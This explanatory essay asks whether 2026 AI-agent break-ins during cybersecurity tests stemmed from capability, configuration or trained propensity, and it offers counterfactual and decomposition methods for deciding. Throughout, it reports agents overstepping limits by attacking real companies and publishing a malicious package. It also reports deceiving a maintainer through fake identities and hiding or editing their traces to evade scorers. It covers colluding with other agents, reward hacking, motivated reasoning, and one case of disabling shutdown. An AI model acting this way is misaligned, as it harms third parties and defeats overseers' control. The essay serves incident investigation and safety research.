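# How to tell whether AI agents misbehave because they are more capable or because they were badly set up

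## What does it mean for capability or configuration to cause an agent's misbehaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps and with little human direction. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, each disclosed that their agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One possible explanation is that models have become so good at finding weaknesses that they get into systems they should not enter. The competing explanation is that people set the agents up badly, with the wrong instructions, permissions or network connections, and that a better setup would have prevented the break-ins.

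The two companies' cases differ in how the agents reached the internet. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told that there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything", the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's models had no direct connection and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software (OpenAI, 2026). It would not be quite accurate to attribute Anthropic's case to configuration and OpenAI's to capability, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

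### The terms

An incident is an event in which an agent took an out-of-bounds action against a real system or person. An action is out of bounds if the agent's operators had not authorised it, whether or not it succeeded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a stricter definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. That definition requires harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm counts only as a "hazard". The wider definition is more useful for finding early warnings because it includes failed attempts.

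It can be hard to tell whether an action was "authorised" because people authorise a task in ordinary language, while software grants permissions one operation at a time, as Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. In Huang's example, an investor using a coding agent from the company Replit wrote his key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, and no single step had triggered a hard stop. Authorisation should therefore depend on what the operators agreed to, not on what the settings permitted. Otherwise, nothing that a badly configured system allowed an agent to do could count as misbehaviour.

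Capability is what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is how likely a model is to take an out-of-bounds action when it could. A model can easily have a dangerous capability but little propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody to build a bioweapon but refrains.

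Configuration is everything people set around the model: instructions, permissions, network access, safeguards, monitoring, and whether the task can be solved. Anthropic warns that agents facing an impossible task or an offline target often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to stray outside the exercise.

Exposure is how much agents are used, counted in runs, steps or hours. More exposure can produce more incidents even when nothing else has changed. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and with twice as many runs of the same kind it should expect about six. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before serious incidents become common. One example might be a rise in failed attempts to escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems).

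### The counterfactual test

Roughly, something caused an incident if the incident would not have happened without it. An investigator can therefore change one thing at a time, asking whether a weaker model would have done the same in the same setup, and whether the same model would have done it in a correct setup. The two answers can combine in four ways.

| Weaker model, same setup | Same model, correct setup | Diagnosis |
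|---|---|---|
| Still happens | Does not happen | Configuration: the mistake was enough, even for a modest model |
| Does not happen | Still happens | Capability: correct settings would not have stopped this model |
| Does not happen | Does not happen | Both were necessary, and "which one?" has no single answer |
| Still happens | Still happens | Neither was necessary: either would have been enough alone, or the cause lies elsewhere |

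The case where capability and configuration were both necessary deserves the most attention because it is probably common. For example, an agent might break into a system using an exposed password, but only after hours of work that last year's model could not have sustained. Removing either the password or the ability to sustain that work would have prevented the incident. Each cause is fully responsible in that sense, so any attempt to give them shares that add up to 100% is arbitrary.

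Capability and configuration can also cause misbehaviour together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as a hazard a state in which safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. By that standard, an adequate setup can become faulty when someone swaps in a stronger model, even if nobody changes a setting. Whoever writes the incident report could then correctly give either misconfiguration or capability as the cause.

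If neither using a weaker model nor correcting the setup prevents the incident on its own, it helps to test both changes together. If the incident then disappears, either the stronger model's capability or the setup mistake was enough to cause it. If it persists, capability and configuration have little to do with it, and the model's propensity is the natural explanation to consider.

The test is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a correct setup. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that had no direct internet connection. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. The escape looks like a clear case of capability if a correct setup means the environment as its designers intended it, but if a correct setup includes the usual safeguards, both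 capability and configuration may well be causes.

The word "weaker" raises a different problem, because two models rarely differ only in skill. Anthropic built a simulated copy of its most worrying incident and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models probably didn't improve because they were less skilled. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the biased reasoning it had found behind the attack. Swapping models to test capability can therefore end up testing propensity instead.

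### Propensity, and what "autonomy" mixes together

Capability and configuration do not cover propensity, a model's tendency to act in a particular way. In a third 2026 case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nobody had left a connection open by accident, and the model did not have to bypass a barrier to get online. It had the skill to take these actions, but that does not explain why it took them without approval.

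Most recent frameworks have three parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment as the conditions for losing control of an AI system. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, uses means, motive and opportunity. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiply the scores. Multiplying them reflects joint causation, because a score near zero on any factor pulls the whole risk towards zero. But evasion of monitoring is a property of the model, and the product has no separate term for permissions or network access, so it can't be used to measure configuration.

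The evidence suggests that propensity is separate from capability. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models and concluded that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but Gemini failed more often in their simulated scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports that general capability is largely decoupled from a model's safety propensity under pressure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested harmless traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and found that propensities predict differences in task performance between systems with similar abilities.

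*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment, with real prompts and safety mechanisms in place. These definitions are sensible for judging a product but awkward for finding causes, because a change of prompt or filter shows up as a change in propensity. To separate the causes, researchers have to hold the configuration fixed when they compare propensities.

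"Rising autonomy", a popular explanation for agent incidents, also conflates the causes. When people say that agents have become more autonomous, they may mean that agents can work longer without help, which is capability. They may mean that agents more often continue past an obstacle when they should stop and ask, which is propensity. Or they may mean that users have stopped requiring approval for each step, which is configuration. Huang and colleagues classify autonomy, which they define as sustained goal-directed action without human intervention, under capability, and exploration beyond the authorised scope under motive. In an actual incident, the same hours of activity involve both. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model needs considerable ability to keep working that long, and its failure to stop is a matter of propensity.

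### Why one incident rarely settles it

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, says that "behavior underdetermines motivation". In one of its examples, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, even though their instructions told them to allow it. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the behaviour disappeared once researchers clarified the priority. From the original transcript alone, it could have been read as either confusion or self-preservation.

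Chance adds to the ambiguity. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. Because a single incident shows only one of the ways a model might behave, the counterfactual test has to compare rates of misbehaviour rather than the yes-or-no outcomes in the table above. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but as it gathered this kind of evidence, it found misalignment in them as well.

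Varying the conditions of a task can show why an agent misbehaved in a way that rereading the transcript cannot. The same essay describes a coding task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file, but a check blocked the commit because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the check and left the errors unfixed. To test whether it had misunderstood the task or was avoiding the work, the researchers reduced the number of errors step by step, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. When asked about the situation in the third person, the model never said that the errors should stay. Both results fit avoidance much better than confusion.

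A trend over months can work in the same way if somebody also measures the right things. If capability drives the incidents, stronger models should cause more of them per run even when the setup stays fixed. If configuration drives them, the rate should be higher with worse settings and fall when people correct them. If propensity does, equally able models with different training should have different rates. And if only exposure has grown, the number of incidents will rise while the rate per run stays flat.

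### Sorting the causes of a single incident

Investigators still have to start from individual cases, and Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for doing so. They treat an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes. This approach comes from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an unsafe act back to the supervision and organisation behind it.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it encountered. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They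 are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from the system and its context. Ezell and colleagues stress that they don't use the term to imply a human-like mind, and they admit that the other two categories overlap. For instance, a badly specified reward is part of the system but also encodes the goal of the task. They advise choosing whichever category points to a useful fix.

They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data through hidden instructions in an email. The system factor was that the scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was that an attacker had placed the email in an inbox Copilot could read. For the cognitive error, Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them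 and complied anyway. They could not determine which from public information, and the two errors would need different remedies.

Better records would help settle which cause was responsible, and Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the causes it can test. System documentation and change logs help test system factors. User prompts, the outside material an agent read and details of its tools help test contextual ones. The model's reasoning traces and actions are relevant to all three categories, though the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. To reconstruct the incident, investigators may also need the exact model version, the runtime settings and access to the system itself. Outsiders cannot run the counterfactual test without this access, because it requires changing something and rerunning the agent to see what happens. Records also have to be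 kept long enough to be used. Anthropic identified one of its incidents in August 2026, seven months after it took place, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to trace misconduct back to the training that reinforced it. It asks that they be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

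Ezell and colleagues' categories only partly match capability, propensity and configuration. Configuration falls under two of them, since the system prompt counts as a system factor and tool access as a contextual one. Propensity appears under training and decision errors. Capability hardly appears, because the scheme covers things that went wrong, and an agent that finds an unknown flaw has, in a narrow sense, done something very well. The closest entry to capability is training data that enables misuse. An investigator could follow the scheme exactly and describe OpenAI's incident in full without recording that an earlier model might have been unable to cause it.

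### What hangs on the answer

If configuration is the main cause, the remedies are familiar and fairly easy to apply. Operators can seal the test environment, check that it is sealed before each run, state in the instructions what is off limits, and confirm that the task has a solution. Anthropic adopted similar measures after its incidents.

If propensity is the main cause, those measures only contain the problem, and developers have to change the training. Anthropic reports that training environments that a model can cheat in, or can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix in a spring 2026 review. The difference matters even for small fixes. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands will probably stop a model that made a mistake, but a model deliberately subverting its overseers will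 look for a way around it.

Capability is the least comfortable answer, because any setup would then work only for a limited time. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in an outside investigation of the OpenAI incident, told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that concentrating on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months. Her argument assumes that the agents keep the same motivations, and she wants common standards for training that removes the motive to cheat. But if neither the setup nor the training can improve as fast as the models do, the remaining option is to slow AI development. Anthropic gives much the same reason for supporting a coordinated, verifiable way to pace it.

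## What went wrong in the 2026 incidents, and what did investigators blame?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were all running capture-the-flag exercises when their agents attacked real targets. In these exercises, an agent must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. All three had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking. In each case, the investigators concluded that the agents were still trying to complete the exercise. They have found it much harder to say why the agents went so far, and Anthropic has changed its explanation.

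### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes but could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI reports that they escaped through a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in that service. They then found exposed credentials on the public internet and used them to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role than an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

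Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack was out of scope but joined anyway.

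Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Many of the runs ended early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity tailed off. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. On July 19, OpenAI got an alert about different activity inside its own infrastructure. Its staff connected that activity to the break-in the next day, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

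OpenAI says the agents tried to steal the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce a correct flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have helped much, because the agents already had them. Their account deserves some caution because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

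OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also faults its security controls, which it says needed strengthening given what the models could do, and its training, which had rewarded some forms of cheating.

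The description "rare" seems too generous, because more than a fifth of the tasks had no known solution and OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. OpenAI had also seen agents misuse the same package service from May onwards, and had repaired an earlier breach of that service only days before the attack began.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular led to the open connection. The prompts also described the environment as a simulation and did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

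The case with the most serious impact began when Irregular gave a fictional target company a name that happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke in, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

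An internal research model that could not reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 alternatives. It broke into one company's application using basic, well-known techniques. Later in the run, it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry that most Python software is installed from, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the registry removed it, within about an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that test new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

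In the fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January after it could not abort its task. A working way to abort might have prevented this, but Anthropic has not yet studied the incident as closely as the others.

The victims did not stop the intrusions, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed them.

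### How Anthropic changed its verdict

On July 30 Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). Its argument was reasonable on its face. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were simulated. Realistic-looking targets are common in such tests, and attacking a target was the assignment. The models exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login, and none of them pursued a goal of its own. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic took as a cautiously hopeful sign.

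Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. Anthropic accepted that the model believed this, but thought the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour regardless.

By August 31, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In its full assessment in September, the company found biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said.

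Most of the facts from July stayed the same after this change. Anthropic added tests of whether Mythos 5's stated belief followed from the evidence. In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

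This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run. The original was busy with a task and had been falsely told in its prompt that there was no internet access, while the copies had not read that prompt and were asked the question directly. The model had fair grounds to trust the false statement, which may well explain some of the gap.

The change over the course of the run is harder to explain in the same way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, out of roughly 1,880, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went online. The model became more confident that it was in a simulation even as evidence grew that the internet was real. If it had simply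 been misled at the start, its confidence should have fallen.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic presented the question as a private note (27% of the time) than when it didn't (13%). When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In replays of the incident, clearer signs that the internet was real changed the model's statements much more than its actions.

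None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak hints of a mismatch. Because Anthropic relied on other language models to classify most of the answers, it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

The verdict fits some of the models better than others. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised from the evidence that its target was real, but assumed the target was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. Anthropic faults the model for attacking without checking that it was authorised to. The internal research model put real effort into testing whether the internet was genuine, and concluded that it was on a full replica. Its decision to stop looks less reassuring because it usually carried on in the reruns.

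Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it no longer thinks the open connection and the misleading prompt almost fully explain them. This revision is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interests. In July Anthropic attributed a good part of the fault to a partner's test environment, and by September it attributed much of it to its own models.

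### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's case helps test Anthropic's first explanation, because it involved Mythos 5 but no false statement about the internet. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 out-of-bounds actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

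In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

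The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

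AISI blamed several factors, including the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the exercise without going out of scope. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions. The exercise was also not monitored as it ran. But AISI says the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

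In its first public response, carried by Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic focused on testing and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, AISI and Anthropic had each published an investigation of the model itself. Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

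AISI's investigators found the same pattern of reasoning that Anthropic had described. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often stated, wrongly, that the project's maintainer was a simulated character. In one common argument, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file.

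The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most, but every model tested produced some. All of these justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. Honest confusion should produce at least a few mistakes in the other direction, so this is good evidence for what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. It also makes it unlikely that the false prompt in Anthropic's tests was the only source of Mythos 5's belief, although AISI's exercise mixed a fictional network with the real internet, which could confuse a model.

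### Poor containment

Disputes about blame also arise outside security tests. After outages at Amazon in 2026, the company disputed how far AI was responsible. Workplace cases can be harder to judge than break-ins, because an agent doing ordinary work may already have permission to make the change that causes the damage, and so may not visibly cross any barrier. An employer and a critic can then agree on what happened but still disagree on whether to blame the person who granted the permission or the agent that misused it.

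The case for blaming containment in the security tests is that every incident involved a missing barrier, so the incidents revealed more about careless testing than about AI. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open, AISI had provided one without restricting where it led, and OpenAI had let agents that should have been isolated share a service and a set of credentials. Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The tested models also lacked the safeguards that customers' models have. Anthropic says the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

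Blaming weak containment for an incident is informative only if competent people would have built something stronger at the time, since strong enough containment would stop any agent. That holds for Anthropic's open connection, which a check before each run should have revealed. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents got out through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about, shortly after OpenAI had fixed a different one.

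Poor containment also explains only how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it would invent fake people to deceive a volunteer programmer. Many agents with internet access do not do this, and most of the runs in AISI's own test proceeded as intended. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it separately investigates the model's behaviour as a contributing cause.

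### Rising capability

Someone who blames capability can accept nearly all of the containment explanation and still ask why these setups failed in 2026 rather than earlier. The clearest support for this view comes from AISI, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with previous generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

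In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

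In OpenAI's incident, agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They got that far partly because there were many of them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. An estimate based on a single agent would have missed what they could do as a group.

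Anthropic's cases are the main difficulty for the view that greater capability was to blame. Intruders have exploited weak passwords and pages that expose credentials for decades, and no model had to find a complex new flaw. Sustaining such a long effort may still have required capability, since an older model might have lost track of the task well before the 1,400th action, around which Mythos 5's malicious package went online. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that an older model would have failed in the same setup, and the January incident involved an early version of a model that preceded the other production models involved.

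Capability also cannot explain the choice to attack. OpenAI describes its internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the internal model drove most of the intrusion. This comparison is not conclusive, because scale is only a rough proxy for skill and the internal model's training had aimed to improve its persistence and its collaboration with other agents. But it fits the earlier evidence that propensity varies separately from capability.

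### Faulty dispositions from training

The remaining explanation is that the models had learned to behave this way. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If cheating earns the reward, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

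OpenAI found that one training task had rewarded an agent for cheating. The agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into the environment where the original was stored and copied it. Reviews of past training runs showed that various kinds of cheating had become more common as training went on, as did out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate with one another through improvised channels. All of these behaviors also occurred in July.

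To test whether reward hacking in training could cause this kind of misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that could be passed by cheating. In simulations drawing on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of potentially harmful actions.

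The experiment shows that bad training environments can be enough to produce this kind of behaviour. It does not show that they caused Anthropic's incidents, because the company trained the experimental model on a concentrated set of flaws that it tries to filter out of its products. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training progressed, which counts against the simplest explanation, that training steadily reinforced the reasoning. The training explanation is well supported for OpenAI's internal model but still largely a hypothesis for Mythos 5.

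The exercises instructed the models to hack, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so a sceptic could also argue that the models were following instructions rather than showing a faulty disposition. This argument is strongest for Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for its assigned target. It is much weaker for OpenAI's agents, because an agent that had simply misunderstood its instructions would have had no reason to hide its actions, and Wijk and colleagues found these agents researching how to alter or delete their own transcripts so that the scorer would not notice their cheating.

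Even when training is to blame, configuration can still be partly at fault. OpenAI reports that its models learned to probe and exploit their surroundings particularly when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken during training. Some of those faults were subtle misconfigurations that are difficult to eliminate at the scale of its training runs. An agent that is rewarded for getting around a broken environment may also look for gaps in a correctly configured one. A configuration mistake in training can therefore lead to a tendency that appears in testing months later, and an investigator who examines only the test environment will not find the mistake.

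### METR's call for independent investigations

METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions before the OpenAI incident prompted it to call for independent investigations. METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, The Decoder reports. An investigation should establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

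For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would test the training explanation much more directly than reading transcripts does. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The work at OpenAI fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues investigated seven agreed questions and concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI had also stopped running the internal research model before the investigators arrived. Their findings are strong on what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account for the claim that training taught the agents to do it.

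METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers all four incidents, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Järviniemi and colleagues say that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case by early December 2026. Its most recent work on Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a different subject with much less access, relying solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but required no redactions.

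## Are incidents rising faster than the use of agents?

The main public counts of AI incidents all rose between 2024 and early 2026, but people also used agents much more over that period. Wider use alone can raise a count, so a rise is evidence about capability, propensity or configuration only if the count grew faster than use.

### The arithmetic behind a count

The number of incidents is the product of four numbers:

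*incidents = runs × chance that a run meets an opening × chance that the agent takes it × chance that it succeeds*

An opening is any way to act out of bounds that the agent recognises, such as an open connection or an exposed password. By definition, successes per run equal openings per run times attempts per opening times successes per attempt, so anyone explaining a rise in successes per run has to say which of these three numbers went up. If a run can have several openings, the first number is an average count instead of a probability, and the equation still holds.

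"Incident" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier definition, because the last factor excludes failed attempts. Without that factor, the product is the total number of attempts.

Each cause mainly moves one factor, but none of them moves only one.

| Factor | Main cause | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Exposure | Capability, because people give more work to better agents |
| Chance of meeting an opening | Configuration | Capability, because a skilled agent recognises more openings; propensity, because some agents go looking for them |
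| Chance of taking it | Propensity | Configuration, through vague instructions or impossible tasks |
| Chance of success | Capability | Configuration, through weak passwords or a monitor that blocks the action |

Capability is the hardest factor to separate because it can affect nearly all the others. If people run more agents because the agents have improved, the growth in runs is partly an effect of capability. Counting all of that growth as exposure is correct as accounting, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the models had not improved.

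Runs are also an imperfect unit of exposure because longer runs give an agent more time to encounter an opening to misbehave. If the average run doubles in length, openings per run may roughly double even though nobody has changed a setting. Steps or hours are better units when the length of runs is changing.

### An invented example

Suppose agents complete 1 million runs in a year. They have an opportunity to misbehave in 1% of runs, which gives 10,000 opportunities. They take 2% of those, making 200 attempts, and one attempt in ten succeeds, causing 20 incidents.

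A few years later, there are 4 million runs. Openings still occur in 1% of runs, and agents still attempt to use 2% of those openings, which gives 800 attempts. But the agents are more skilled, so 30% of attempts succeed, causing 240 incidents. Incidents have risen twelvefold while use has risen fourfold, so the rate per run has tripled. Attempts have also risen fourfold, which is a good sign that propensity and configuration have not changed.

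One way to divide the rise between use and capability is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The twelvefold rise combines a factor of 4 from use and a factor of 3 from capability. The logarithm of 4 is 56% of the logarithm of 12, so use accounts for 56% of the growth and capability for 44%. These shares don't depend on which change came first, but they can look odd when one factor falls. If better training had also halved the attempt rate, there would be 120 incidents, and the shares would be 77% for use, 61% for capability and minus 39% for propensity.

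In plain counts, incidents rose by 220, from 20 to 240. Growth in use alone would have added 60 incidents, and growth in capability alone would have added 40. The other 120 required both changes, because growth in use added 600 attempts and growth in capability raised the success rate of those attempts by 20 percentage points.

The arithmetic is correct whichever factor is assumed to have grown first, so people can choose the order that favors the cause they want to blame. Capability accounts for 160 incidents if use grew first, and use accounts for 180 if capability did.

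### Older versions of the same problem

Social scientists have handled this for decades with Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two cities, into a part due to who lives there and a part due to how often each group dies. She divided the interaction evenly between the two parts by using averages. In the invented example, multiplying the 600 additional attempts by the average success rate of 20% attributes 120 of the added incidents to greater use. Multiplying the 20-percentage-point rise in the success rate by the average of 500 attempts attributes the other 100 to capability. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied similar reasoning to wage gaps in 1973, and later versions often report the interaction separately.

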